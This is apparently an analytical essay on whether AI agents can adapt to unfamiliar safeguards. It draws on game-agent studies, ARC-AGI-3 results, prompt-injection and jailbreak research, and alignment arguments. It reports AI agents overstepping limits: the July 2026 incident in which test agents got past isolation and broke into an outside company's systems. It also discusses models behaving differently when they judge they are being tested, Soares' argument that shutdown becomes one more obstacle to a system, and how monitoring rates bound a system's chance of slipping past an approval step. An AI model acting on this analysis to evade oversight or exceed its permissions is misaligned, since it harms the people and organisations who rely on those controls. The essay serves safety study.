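The proof extracts the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. One could ask the agent to make the lever work either at most 30 times in 100 pulls or more than 30, and see which it chooses. Repeating this with other numbers shows where its choice switches, which indicates how often the lever works.

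If the lever works half the time and δ is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for goals with up to 101 sub-goals and 0.05 for goals with up to 401. So even an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent must have a good model of its environment if its goals are long enough. The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly even if nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

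This result assumes a finite number of states and an agent that sees the full current state and never chooses actions at random. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out a permanent shutdown or a Sokoban box stuck in a corner. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses agents that see only part of their environment.

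Neither theorem shows that any real agent is this capable, so they do not refute the argument from brittleness. They help explain why agents are brittle, because an agent with a poor model of its environment must fail under some shifts or at some goals. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changed environments than to pursue new goals in an unchanged one. An office system that could carry out any instruction under its usual rules might therefore lack the knowledge to deal with a new approval step.

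However, the knowledge that makes an agent adaptable is not tied to its training goals. Anyone with an accurate model of an environment could in principle use the model to plan for any goal there. The theorems show only that a policy contains this knowledge, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### How new is a held-out task?

The training pool of 25 billion tasks is a tiny fraction of the 10⁴⁰ that the generator can produce. A random new task is therefore almost certain to be absent from the pool, so we can infer little from its absence about how unfamiliar it is. All of AdA's tests used the same few shapes and colours and the same kind of rule. Under Wibowo and colleagues' definition, the 1,000 generated tasks arguably involve no distribution shift, since they came from the same distribution as the training pool.

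The 30 hand-written tasks were a harder test, but the researchers had also used scores on hand-written tasks to choose the training settings for their best agent, so those tasks were not completely independent of its development. AdA failed at Spacer Tool, which required something that hardly ever came up in training.

This problem extends beyond AdA. *Before We Adapt* (2026) observes that the training and test environments in studies of generalization mostly share structure. According to *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on many generated variants of an environment can be expected to help in very similar environments, but it often worsens performance on individual variants.

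A stricter method is to hold out whole games. In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (2023), Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues trained a Transformer on expert play from 12 Procgen games and tested it on the other four. The fish game was among the training games, and one of the test games had a ninja jumping between ledges. The network learned to play the new games to some extent from a few expert demonstrations in its memory, with its weights fixed. It did better with more demonstrations.

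This is a larger change than AdA faced, but the network also had more help. It had demonstrations from the same level it then had to play, whereas AdA had to discover what worked by itself. In one of the four games, a simple program that looked up the current situation in the demonstrations and copied the expert's action was competitive with the network.

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several methods on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, leaving some kinds of task out of training. More varied training helped, but entirely new tasks remained difficult for every method.

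*Reward Is Enough* (2025) points out that most agents of this kind are small networks trained from scratch on games or robotics. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the same kind of training to a language model. The model trains on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and is then tested on others, such as Mastermind, that need different strategies. But the model's earlier training data probably included text about Mastermind, so even a game left out of this training may not be new to it.

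It therefore matters whether training included safeguards similar to the new one. Suppose developers train an office system in thousands of simulated companies, each with its own permissions and checks, some of them undocumented. If the system earns reward only for finished work, it will learn to find out which ways of finishing the work are open. A real company's approval step could be absent from that training and still be no more unfamiliar to the system than a new production rule was to AdA. The system might fail to get round a safeguard that worked in an entirely different way, as AdA failed on Spacer Tool.

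After a mistake, AdA could also start again with its memory intact, an advantage the office system might not have. AdA's world was reset, so a dead end wasted at most 40 seconds. A company that noticed a first failed attempt to get round the approval step could investigate, change the safeguard or switch the system off before the system tried again.

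## Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

AdA could work out hidden rules, but only within the one simulated world it trained in. Agents built on language models have much broader training. During 2026, the best of these agents went from failing almost completely at unfamiliar games to solving nearly all of them.

### How they differ from the game agents

A language model is a neural network that is first trained to predict what comes next in a vast collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it some knowledge of almost everything people write about, including video games, office procedures and computer security. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train it on many kinds of task, especially ones like programming where software can check the result. The CoinRun agent had to die many times before it learned to avoid monsters, whereas a language model has already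 trained on text about the monsters in thousands of games.

A language model working as an agent writes out some reasoning, takes an action or uses a tool (such as a program that runs code), and reads the result before continuing. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company trains its models to reason privately before each reply or tool use, keeps this reasoning in the conversation record, and summarizes the record if it grows too long.

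A language-model agent's weights stay fixed while it works, but it can adapt in context using the record of what it has already tried. It can also compare plans in writing, which is a kind of run-time search. KataGo could search too, but it remembered nothing from earlier games.

The written reasoning seems to matter a great deal. In the ARC-AGI-1 test, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that even the newest language models did poorly in March 2026 if they answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

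Some developers also train models specifically to operate a computer. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), they often do this in large numbers of generated environments where software can check the outcome. An office system could therefore plausibly have practised in thousands of simulated companies.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest test, consists of 135 games made by the foundation's own studio. On each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and either presses a key or selects a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The instructions to the model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only covers how to reply.

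The designers tried to make outside knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, and no conventions such as green meaning "go". They rely on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and collide, and that some things pursue goals. The designers also checked that the games differed. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

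Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. This is the sense in which the foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took to finish the level, and h is roughly the median number among the people who finished it. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people do gets 25%, and one that doesn't finish gets nothing. Taking fewer actions than people do earns a little extra, up to a cap. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a five-level game.

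Suppose an agent finishes the first two levels in as many actions as a human, needs twice as many on the third and gets stuck on the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%. If it had finished only the first level, it would have scored 1/15, or about 7%.

### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

The official scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private. At the release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. If every game had five levels, an agent could get that score by finishing the first level of about four games at human speed and nothing else. The next models from two of the leading companies did no better, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly:

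| 2026 | Model | Score with ARC Prize's own set-up |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

In a different set-up, Astra scored 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores.

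The harness affects how much information a model retains between actions. In July, OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarizing long records, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and the public games are easier than the private ones. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

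By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarizes long conversations, using features the model's developer designed.

ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, while with the Provider Adapter they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even at the no-reasoning setting. Memory therefore made more difference than extra reasoning before each move. A company that tested its office system in a set-up with poor memory could badly underestimate how well it would get round an unfamiliar safeguard.

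By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not separate the two harnesses, and its figure for GPT-6 is close to Astra's Provider Adapter score, so these results should not be compared with the 62.7%. The strongest language models had largely overcome brittleness in games of this kind, but many other recent models still failed almost completely. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42%, although both solved 89% of ARC-AGI-1.

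### How Astra works out a game

Astra's notes help explain its success. It wrote down where objects were, what each control did and which actions it planned to take, in a compact notation it made up during the game. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected an AI system to need much more exploration than a person, even when it solved a game.

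ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run programs. In one maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and the patrols' movements. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what happened. These results show what the model and its tools can do together, though the human testers had no such tools.

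An agent that compares its predictions with the results can discover that the rules have changed. KataGo had no such check on its estimates. If the company's approval step queued messages but reported them as sent, an office system that worked like Astra might notice that nobody was replying and investigate.

The games are much simpler than a company. Their rules are fixed and there is always a way to win. Some have an undo button, and nobody reacts when a player tries something suspicious. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. But in Astra's case, the argument from brittleness can no longer be based on the premise that agents mostly fail to adapt to unfamiliar rules.

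### What was missing from the training?

That depends on how unfamiliar the rules were. In Procgen, researchers chose the seeds that generated the training levels, so they knew exactly which levels an agent had practised. Outsiders have no such list for a leading language model, which has trained on an enormous amount of text and on reinforcement learning tasks that its developer mostly keeps private. They therefore cannot separate the environments the model trained on from those it has never seen, and so cannot calculate a true generalization gap.

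Keeping the test private does not solve this problem. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could get round it without ever seeing the private tasks:

1. Ask a model to generate more tasks of the same kind as the public ones.
2. Have the model solve them, and check the solutions with a program.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeat.

After millions of such tasks, a private task would probably resemble something the model had practised. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the developers intended it. Both tests use numbers to stand for colours. The foundation's evidence includes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour for each number, although the prompt had neither named the test nor explained the code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on material about the test,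 but it doesn't show how much that training improved its score.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation gave the private games different rules from the public ones. It also tries to keep its official leaderboard free of systems specially prepared for the test. Such preparation can greatly raise scores. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built using a few of the other games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

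The foundation can't inspect a company's training data, though, and developers had about five months between the release and Astra's test to train on similar games. In March, the foundation argued that a language model's ability to reason depends on how much it knows about the subject. If that is right, it's surprising that Astra did so well in games designed to require almost no knowledge. Either the models have become more general than the foundation thought, or they had practised on games like these, or both. The published scores don't show which.

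Release dates sometimes provide firmer evidence that an environment is unfamiliar to a model. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model cannot have read about that game, but it had probably read a good deal about the original *Slay the Spire*.

An approval step would be new to a language model in the same limited sense. The company could write the approval program after training ended, so the model could not have encountered it in training. But the model would already have read about spam filters, expense approvals and managers who must sign things off, along with many stories of employees who got round such controls. The Pong agent had no comparable knowledge to draw on when its opponent stopped moving.

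### Long office tasks that still go wrong

Agents that succeed in short games are not necessarily reliable at ordinary work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim expenses through an old website. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, check it against emails and bank records, respond to a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

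In the June 2026 results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. GPT-5.5 fully completed about 13%. On an older version of the test, where most tasks take a person about two minutes, Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%, and *cua-speedrun* notes that the reported scores of several models on that version are now higher than people's.

Task length explains part of the difference. The scoring program checks an average of about 27 points in each of the newer tasks. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 27 independent checks would pass them all only 25% of the time.

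The agents could generally click the right buttons and write working code. They failed because they lost track of the task as a whole. They forgot instructions, overlooked messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. They struggled most when success depended on hidden information. The presence of a safeguard is also hidden information if the agent gets no sign of it.

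This weakness differs somewhat from the brittleness of the game agents, because filling in an expense claim is a familiar activity for a language model. It was also found in an earlier group of models. GPT-5.5 did badly on ARC-AGI-3 too, so the June results don't show whether Astra has the same trouble with long tasks.

Unreliability could protect a company if getting round the approval step required a long plan in which every part had to work. But it could also lead a system to break the rule by accident. A system that was busy when the notice about the approval step arrived might overlook it and send the message by chat. A high failure rate also offers little protection when a company runs thousands of copies of an agent. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way round the step, at least one almost certainly would.

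### Agents outside their intended limits

In July 2026, OpenAI agents entered an outside company's systems while being tested, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, both published that August.

The incident is strong evidence against assuming that a trained system will be too incompetent to get past a safeguard. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Earlier that month, agents had disrupted part of its infrastructure. OpenAI repaired it, but within days other agents had got past the repaired controls. These repairs were much closer to a real new safeguard than anything in the game experiments.

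METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents took part even though they recognized that this was outside their assigned task, so a failure to understand their limits does not fully explain the problem. Others refused, and some objected to particular tactics. METR counted about 700 participants among the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

Pressure to finish the task also contributed. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. An office system would be in a similar position if an approval step refused every message, because no permitted action would complete its work.

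The agents were highly skilled but made a basic mistake. They believed that the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI's version did not. Many already had the answers they needed and kept going for days without improving their scores. Like KataGo, they pursued well-developed plans that depended on a false estimate.

It is less clear how much the agents improvised. The test measured hacking, so it required some of the skills they used outside it. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly probed beyond the limits of their tasks during an earlier training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to behave similarly in July. It believes the unauthorized cooperation grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

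So the agents may have been applying habits that training had rewarded, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right. Habit can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI describes some of the weaknesses the agents found as previously unknown, so the agents can't have learned about those from published text. They could still have practised the general approach. METR did not examine the earlier incidents from training, so its report is not an independent check on this.

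The agents also had fewer restrictions than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. It also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Both are the company's own estimates. The monitoring estimate depends on people being able to read a language model's reasoning directly, whereas the Sokoban researchers had to reconstruct their network's plans with probes.

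### Behaviour during tests

Some language models behave differently when they judge that somebody is testing or training them. This matters because a system that cooperated during training and acted on other aims later would need some way to tell when training had ended. Unlike the Pong and CoinRun agents, which had no concept of being in a test, a language model has learned about AI training and testing from text and can reason about whether its current task looks like either.

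The July agents did some of this reasoning when they tried to work out how their answers would be scored, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". But they were trying to pass the current test, not hide an aim until later, and they were wrong about how the scoring worked. A system that planned to wait could make similar mistakes and reveal its aim during a test that it mistook for real use.

A change in behaviour during tests does not prove that a model has a plan. Training might have rewarded extra caution in situations that look like tests, teaching the model a shortcut like the one in Pong. Either way, good behaviour in a test gives developers weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Failures also become harder to interpret. When the Pong agent missed the ball, it was clearly unable to do better. But if a language model fails to get round an approval step during a test, it may be unable to,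 or it may have held back because it was being watched.

Keeping a safeguard out of training can make this problem worse. If the approval step appears only in real use, a system could take it as a sign that training is over. Developers could remove that clue by including the step in some training and in realistic tests, but the system would then get to practise with it.

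## How much failures in small agents say about larger systems

The agents that failed in Pong, CoinRun and Go each learned a single game, while an office system built on a language model would have far broader training. Their failures are strong evidence about whether future systems will be able to get round new safeguards only if those failures were much more likely in one case than in the other. If small agents would probably have failed either way, the evidence is weak.

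### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the comparison exact:

P(able | failure) = P(able) · P(failure | able) / [P(able) · P(failure | able) + P(unable) · P(failure | unable)]

"Able" means that future systems will be able to get round new safeguards, and "failure" means that a small agent failed in a new situation. All the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose somebody starts with a 30% probability for "able", and thinks a small agent would fail 95% of the time if future systems will be unable. The result then depends on how often it would fail if they will be able:

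| P(failure if unable) | P(failure if able) | P(able) before | P(able) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 30% | 28% |
| 95% | 30% | 30% | 12% |

In the first row, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.85 / (0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.95), or 0.255 / 0.92. The failure hardly changes the probability, because it was nearly as likely in one case as in the other.

Ten failures like the one in the first row would also bring the 30% down to about 12%, but only if they were independent. The five learning algorithms that lost at simplified Pong could all learn the same shortcut from the original game, so after the first failure the other four were not very surprising.

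With the numbers in the first row, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. A small agent would adapt 15% of the time if future systems will be able to adapt and 5% of the time if they won't, so seeing one adapt would raise the probability of the first possibility from 30% to about 56%. A few clear cases of adaptation can therefore outweigh many failures, provided the situations really were unfamiliar.

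### Which failures are informative

Whether 85% or 30% is closer to the truth depends on how much memory and variety in training the failed agent had. Agents with as little of both as the Atari agents would almost certainly fail regardless of what future systems can do, so 85% is probably too low for them.

It is harder to judge how much KataGo's failures imply about larger systems, because KataGo was superhuman at its task and searched before each move, as a future system might. But a future system could have blind spots as hard to find as KataGo's and still get past an ordinary safeguard.

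AdA's failure to move objects that it couldn't touch is more informative, because AdA could learn from its earlier attempts. A figure closer to 30% is easier to defend in that case. Language models can also learn from earlier attempts, and they have broad knowledge. But their failures on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 were a poor predictor of later performance, since by September a model had solved nearly all of its games.

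### Taking an action away

The most relevant failures would be those of agents that met a new restriction, but few of the experiments so far imposed one. One exception is the rule against early passing, which left KataGo about as strong as before in ordinary games. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studied restrictions directly, using small versions of poker and two grid games. A second program, the adversary, learned which legal move to take away from the agent in each situation, always leaving at least one. The agent received no information about the adversary and simply had fewer moves to choose from.

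These are an agent's average results in a six-card form of poker:

| When the agent met the restrictions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Never | +0.05 |
| Only in the test, after its training had ended | −0.58 |
| In further training and in the test | −2.65 |
| From the start of its training | −2.71 |

The agent whose training had ended did worse at once, as we would expect from the argument from brittleness. Further training made things worse, though the opponent was learning too and had time to exploit the missing moves. Kujur describes the result as a failure to adapt, but the agent may have had no good way to adapt. Agents that trained with the restrictions from the start did just as badly, and Kujur does not compare their scores with the best possible play under the same restrictions. The scores therefore don't show whether the agents overlooked good moves or had none left.

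The difference is clearer in one of the grid games, where one player heads for a goal while another tries to intercept it. When the adversary chose which move to remove at each position, the first player's average score fell from 0.70 to −0.58. When the move "up" was missing everywhere, the score was 0.71, because the first player took another route.

An approval step for email is more like the missing "up" than like the adversary's choices, because it blocks one kind of action everywhere and leaves the others available. A company could copy the adversary only if it knew which actions mattered most to its system at each moment. But the agent that rerouted had trained with "up" missing, so its success came from selection during training. Kujur reports no test in which an agent on the grid first lost "up" after its weights were fixed.

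The adversary's advantage grew with the size of the poker game. Its removals did about twice as much damage as random ones in a game with some 50 situations, and nearly five times as much in one with 5,531. This trend across four game sizes doesn't show whether a more capable agent would cope better. All of Kujur's agents were small networks or tables of numbers, with at most five moves and no memory of earlier games, so their failures belong in the same category as those of the Atari agents. A more informative experiment would freeze the weights of a system that can learn from its own history, add a restriction with a known workaround, and record how often the system found the workaround.

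### Long tasks and unforeseen obstacles

Kujur's agents had no reason to learn how to cope with a missing move until the adversary took one away. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks that systems trained for long and difficult work will be different. His argument, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), runs roughly as follows:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody could have listed in advance.
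2. A system that gives up or changes its aim at each obstacle will seldom finish such a task.
3. Systems that do finish will therefore tend to be good at noticing an obstacle, understanding it and finding a way past it, while keeping the same target.
4. To a system like this, people who try to shut it down are one more obstacle.

Soares describes such a system as "wanting" its target, but only in the sense that it keeps steering towards it. He adds that the target need not be the one its developers intended. People evolved desires that tended to spread their genes, and then invented birth control.

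If Soares is right, training on long tasks rewards getting past unfamiliar obstacles, much as AdA's training rewarded finding out how new tasks worked. The failures of agents trained on short, uniform tasks would then be weaker evidence about larger systems, because those agents didn't need this skill in training.

Soares admits that the essay is vague, and he offers no experiments. In the discussion below it, Paul Christiano objected that a system might find good ways to achieve whatever its prompt asks for, and adapt them to obstacles, without any lasting aim of its own. People could then change its goal by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do that. This is a serious objection to the last step of the argument, but Christiano grants that the system can adapt, and anyone who relies on brittleness has to assume that it can't.

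Another commenter pointed out that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans, yet does nothing if somebody flips over the board. Its skill covers only obstacles that can arise within the game. But blocked routes are part of ordinary office work, so an office system could learn to deal with them.

A little evidence links adaptability to performance on longer tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* used simple generated tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability to predict how well agents would do on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, where 1 would be perfect. The results are preliminary, and stronger models may do better on both tests for reasons unrelated to adaptability.

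### Whether abilities or values carry over further

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment, so a system's skills will carry over to new situations where its good behaviour does not. He therefore doubts that a system able to get past a safeguard would still comply with it.

His reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and these lessons hold everywhere. Training therefore keeps pulling a system towards general competence, but nothing comparable pulls it towards the goals its developers want, because accurate thinking serves almost any goal. He imagines a company that trains a system in many games to let certain characters remove it from play. The training seems to work until the system becomes far more capable outside the situations it trained on. It then starts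 to avoid shutdown, because staying in operation helps it pursue whatever goal it has.

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He gives five reasons to think that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about:

- Reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, are often small additions to the main model and still work well. Language models also learn a lot about human values from text.
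- A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and leave it alone. Uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to deal with.
- Checking a mathematical proof is generally easier than finding one, and the same seems to hold for plans.
- People seldom go wrong by mistaking a bad situation for a good one. More often they don't know what they want or can't get it.
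- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are able to get it.

These reasons mostly support the claim that a system will understand what people value. Soares expects that too, and says in advance that he would not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against him. He worries that the system will understand what people value but not care about it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* agrees, arguing that the preference for simplicity in neural network training helps clever behaviour generalise more than it helps aligned behaviour. Its author doesn't expect the main problem to be systems that misunderstand what their supervisors want.

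When the coin was moved in CoinRun, the agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal, which is a small example of what Soares describes. But that agent didn't understand what its designers wanted, and Millidge's argument is about systems that do. Millidge's evidence is also dated. In 2024 he cited the general struggles of AI agents as a sign that acting in the world is much harder than judging it, but agents have improved a great deal since. Soares acknowledges a different weakness in his own view. He expects little further evidence before the change he predicts, so people who doubt it now may keep doubting it until it is too late.

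*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them. An approval step is a form of supervision, so Millidge's view fits the company's situation better while the step works. If the system got past the approval step, the company would depend on the system's values carrying over without supervision.

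Neither view gives much support to the argument from brittleness. Soares expects a later system's abilities to leap ahead at some point. If he is right, today's small agents were likely to fail whether or not that system will be able to get round safeguards. If Millidge is right, a capable system would respect the approval step because it had good values, and its competence would not matter.

### Size and robustness in language models

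In Procgen, larger networks did better on new levels. Several teams have tested language models more narrowly, by measuring how easily an attacker can mislead them with specially written text.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights, mostly on sorting texts into two classes. The attacker added a short string of text to each input and succeeded if this turned a right answer into a wrong one. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion weights. But when the task was to spot spam, one model was easier to fool than another a fiftieth of its size, and when it was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

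Size helped more consistently when the models also trained on examples of the attack. Larger models then needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness, but they used more computing power.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation an attacker needs to make a model comply with half of a set of harmful requests. Going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights multiplied that amount by 20 for an attack that needs a lot of computation, but only by 2.8 for one that needs little. The factor of 20 overstates the larger model's safety, because the attacker has to run the model many times and a model 14 times as large takes about 14 times as much computation to run. Within ten attempts, the second attack succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model and 99% of requests to the smallest.

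*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people hid instructions in emails, web pages and code that an AI agent would read. All 13 models were vulnerable. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model's general capability was only weakly related to its robustness. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also showed little or no consistent relation between the two, and extra reasoning did not necessarily make models more robust.

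Larger models can be more vulnerable than smaller ones. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), models had to rank documents that might contain planted instructions, and the larger models were usually easier to mislead. This may be because models that are better at following instructions are also better at following planted ones.

How developers protect a model may matter more than its size. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of publicly known attacks on each of four leading models, looking for any that would get the model to comply with most harmful requests in a whole field. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,200.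 These were basic attacks, and FAR.AI cautions that withstanding them does not make a model secure. In a British government study, all five models sometimes broke the rules of security tests, and their capability did not clearly predict how often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Large language models can therefore stay brittle in the way KataGo was, with weaknesses that a determined attacker can find. This somewhat supports the view that brittleness will persist as systems grow. But an agent that obeys a planted instruction once in 200 attempts may still be very good at finding another way to send a blocked message.

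### One success is enough

Most tests of brittleness report an average, such as the share of new levels that an agent solves. These averages can mislead, because a system looking for a way round a safeguard may have to succeed only once. Worst-case results can mislead for the same reason. KataGo's losses to its adversary prove that it can fail, but a system that fails in some situations may still find one in which it gets past a safeguard.

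In the competition with planted instructions, participants succeeded in only about 3% of attempts, but they made about 272,000 attempts and so succeeded 8,648 times. The successes continued at a roughly constant rate. Halder (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, likewise finds that attackers succeed more often as they make more attempts, in models with 3 billion to 70 billion weights. These attackers were trying to mislead a model, whereas the office system would be trying to get past a safeguard, but in both cases a low success rate can still produce many successes over many attempts.

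However, attackers in a competition can fail as often as they like. Suppose that each attempt to get past the approval step succeeds with probability p, and that the company notices each failed attempt with probability d and then switches the system off. If the system otherwise keeps trying,

chance that it eventually succeeds = p / (p + d − p · d)

These examples use a 0.5% chance that each attempt works (p) and made-up values for the share of failed attempts the company notices (d). If the company notices none, the system is certain to succeed eventually. If it notices 1%, the system's chance of success is about a third, and if it notices 10%, about 5%. Even modest monitoring therefore helps a lot when each attempt is unlikely to work. The formula assumes that p stays the same, but p would rise if the system learned from its failures. If there is no way round the safeguard, p is zero and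 the system will fail however often it tries.

### When the safeguard is the brittle party

An approval program that is a trained model also faces a distribution shift, because it has to judge messages from a system it never trained with.

Howe and colleagues' experiments show how such a program might fail. They trained models to resist strings added at the end of a text, then put the strings elsewhere, which a person would see as nearly the same trick. When the string came nine tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

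Howe and colleagues also compared the computing power used for attack and defence. At any given model size, the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computing power. This advantage shrank as models grew, so the researchers think defenders could eventually come out ahead if the trend continues.

Millidge makes an exception to his argument. A reward model that generally judges well may still have flaws, and another system could find them by training directly against its scores, much as the Go adversaries found flaws in KataGo by training against it.

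If the approval program is a trained model, the failures of trained agents in new situations make it more likely that there are messages the program would wrongly approve, but less likely that the office system could work out which ones. The system might still send one by accident, because it writes in a way the program has never seen. A mail server that holds every message until a person releases it would not have this weakness, though the person could still approve the wrong message.
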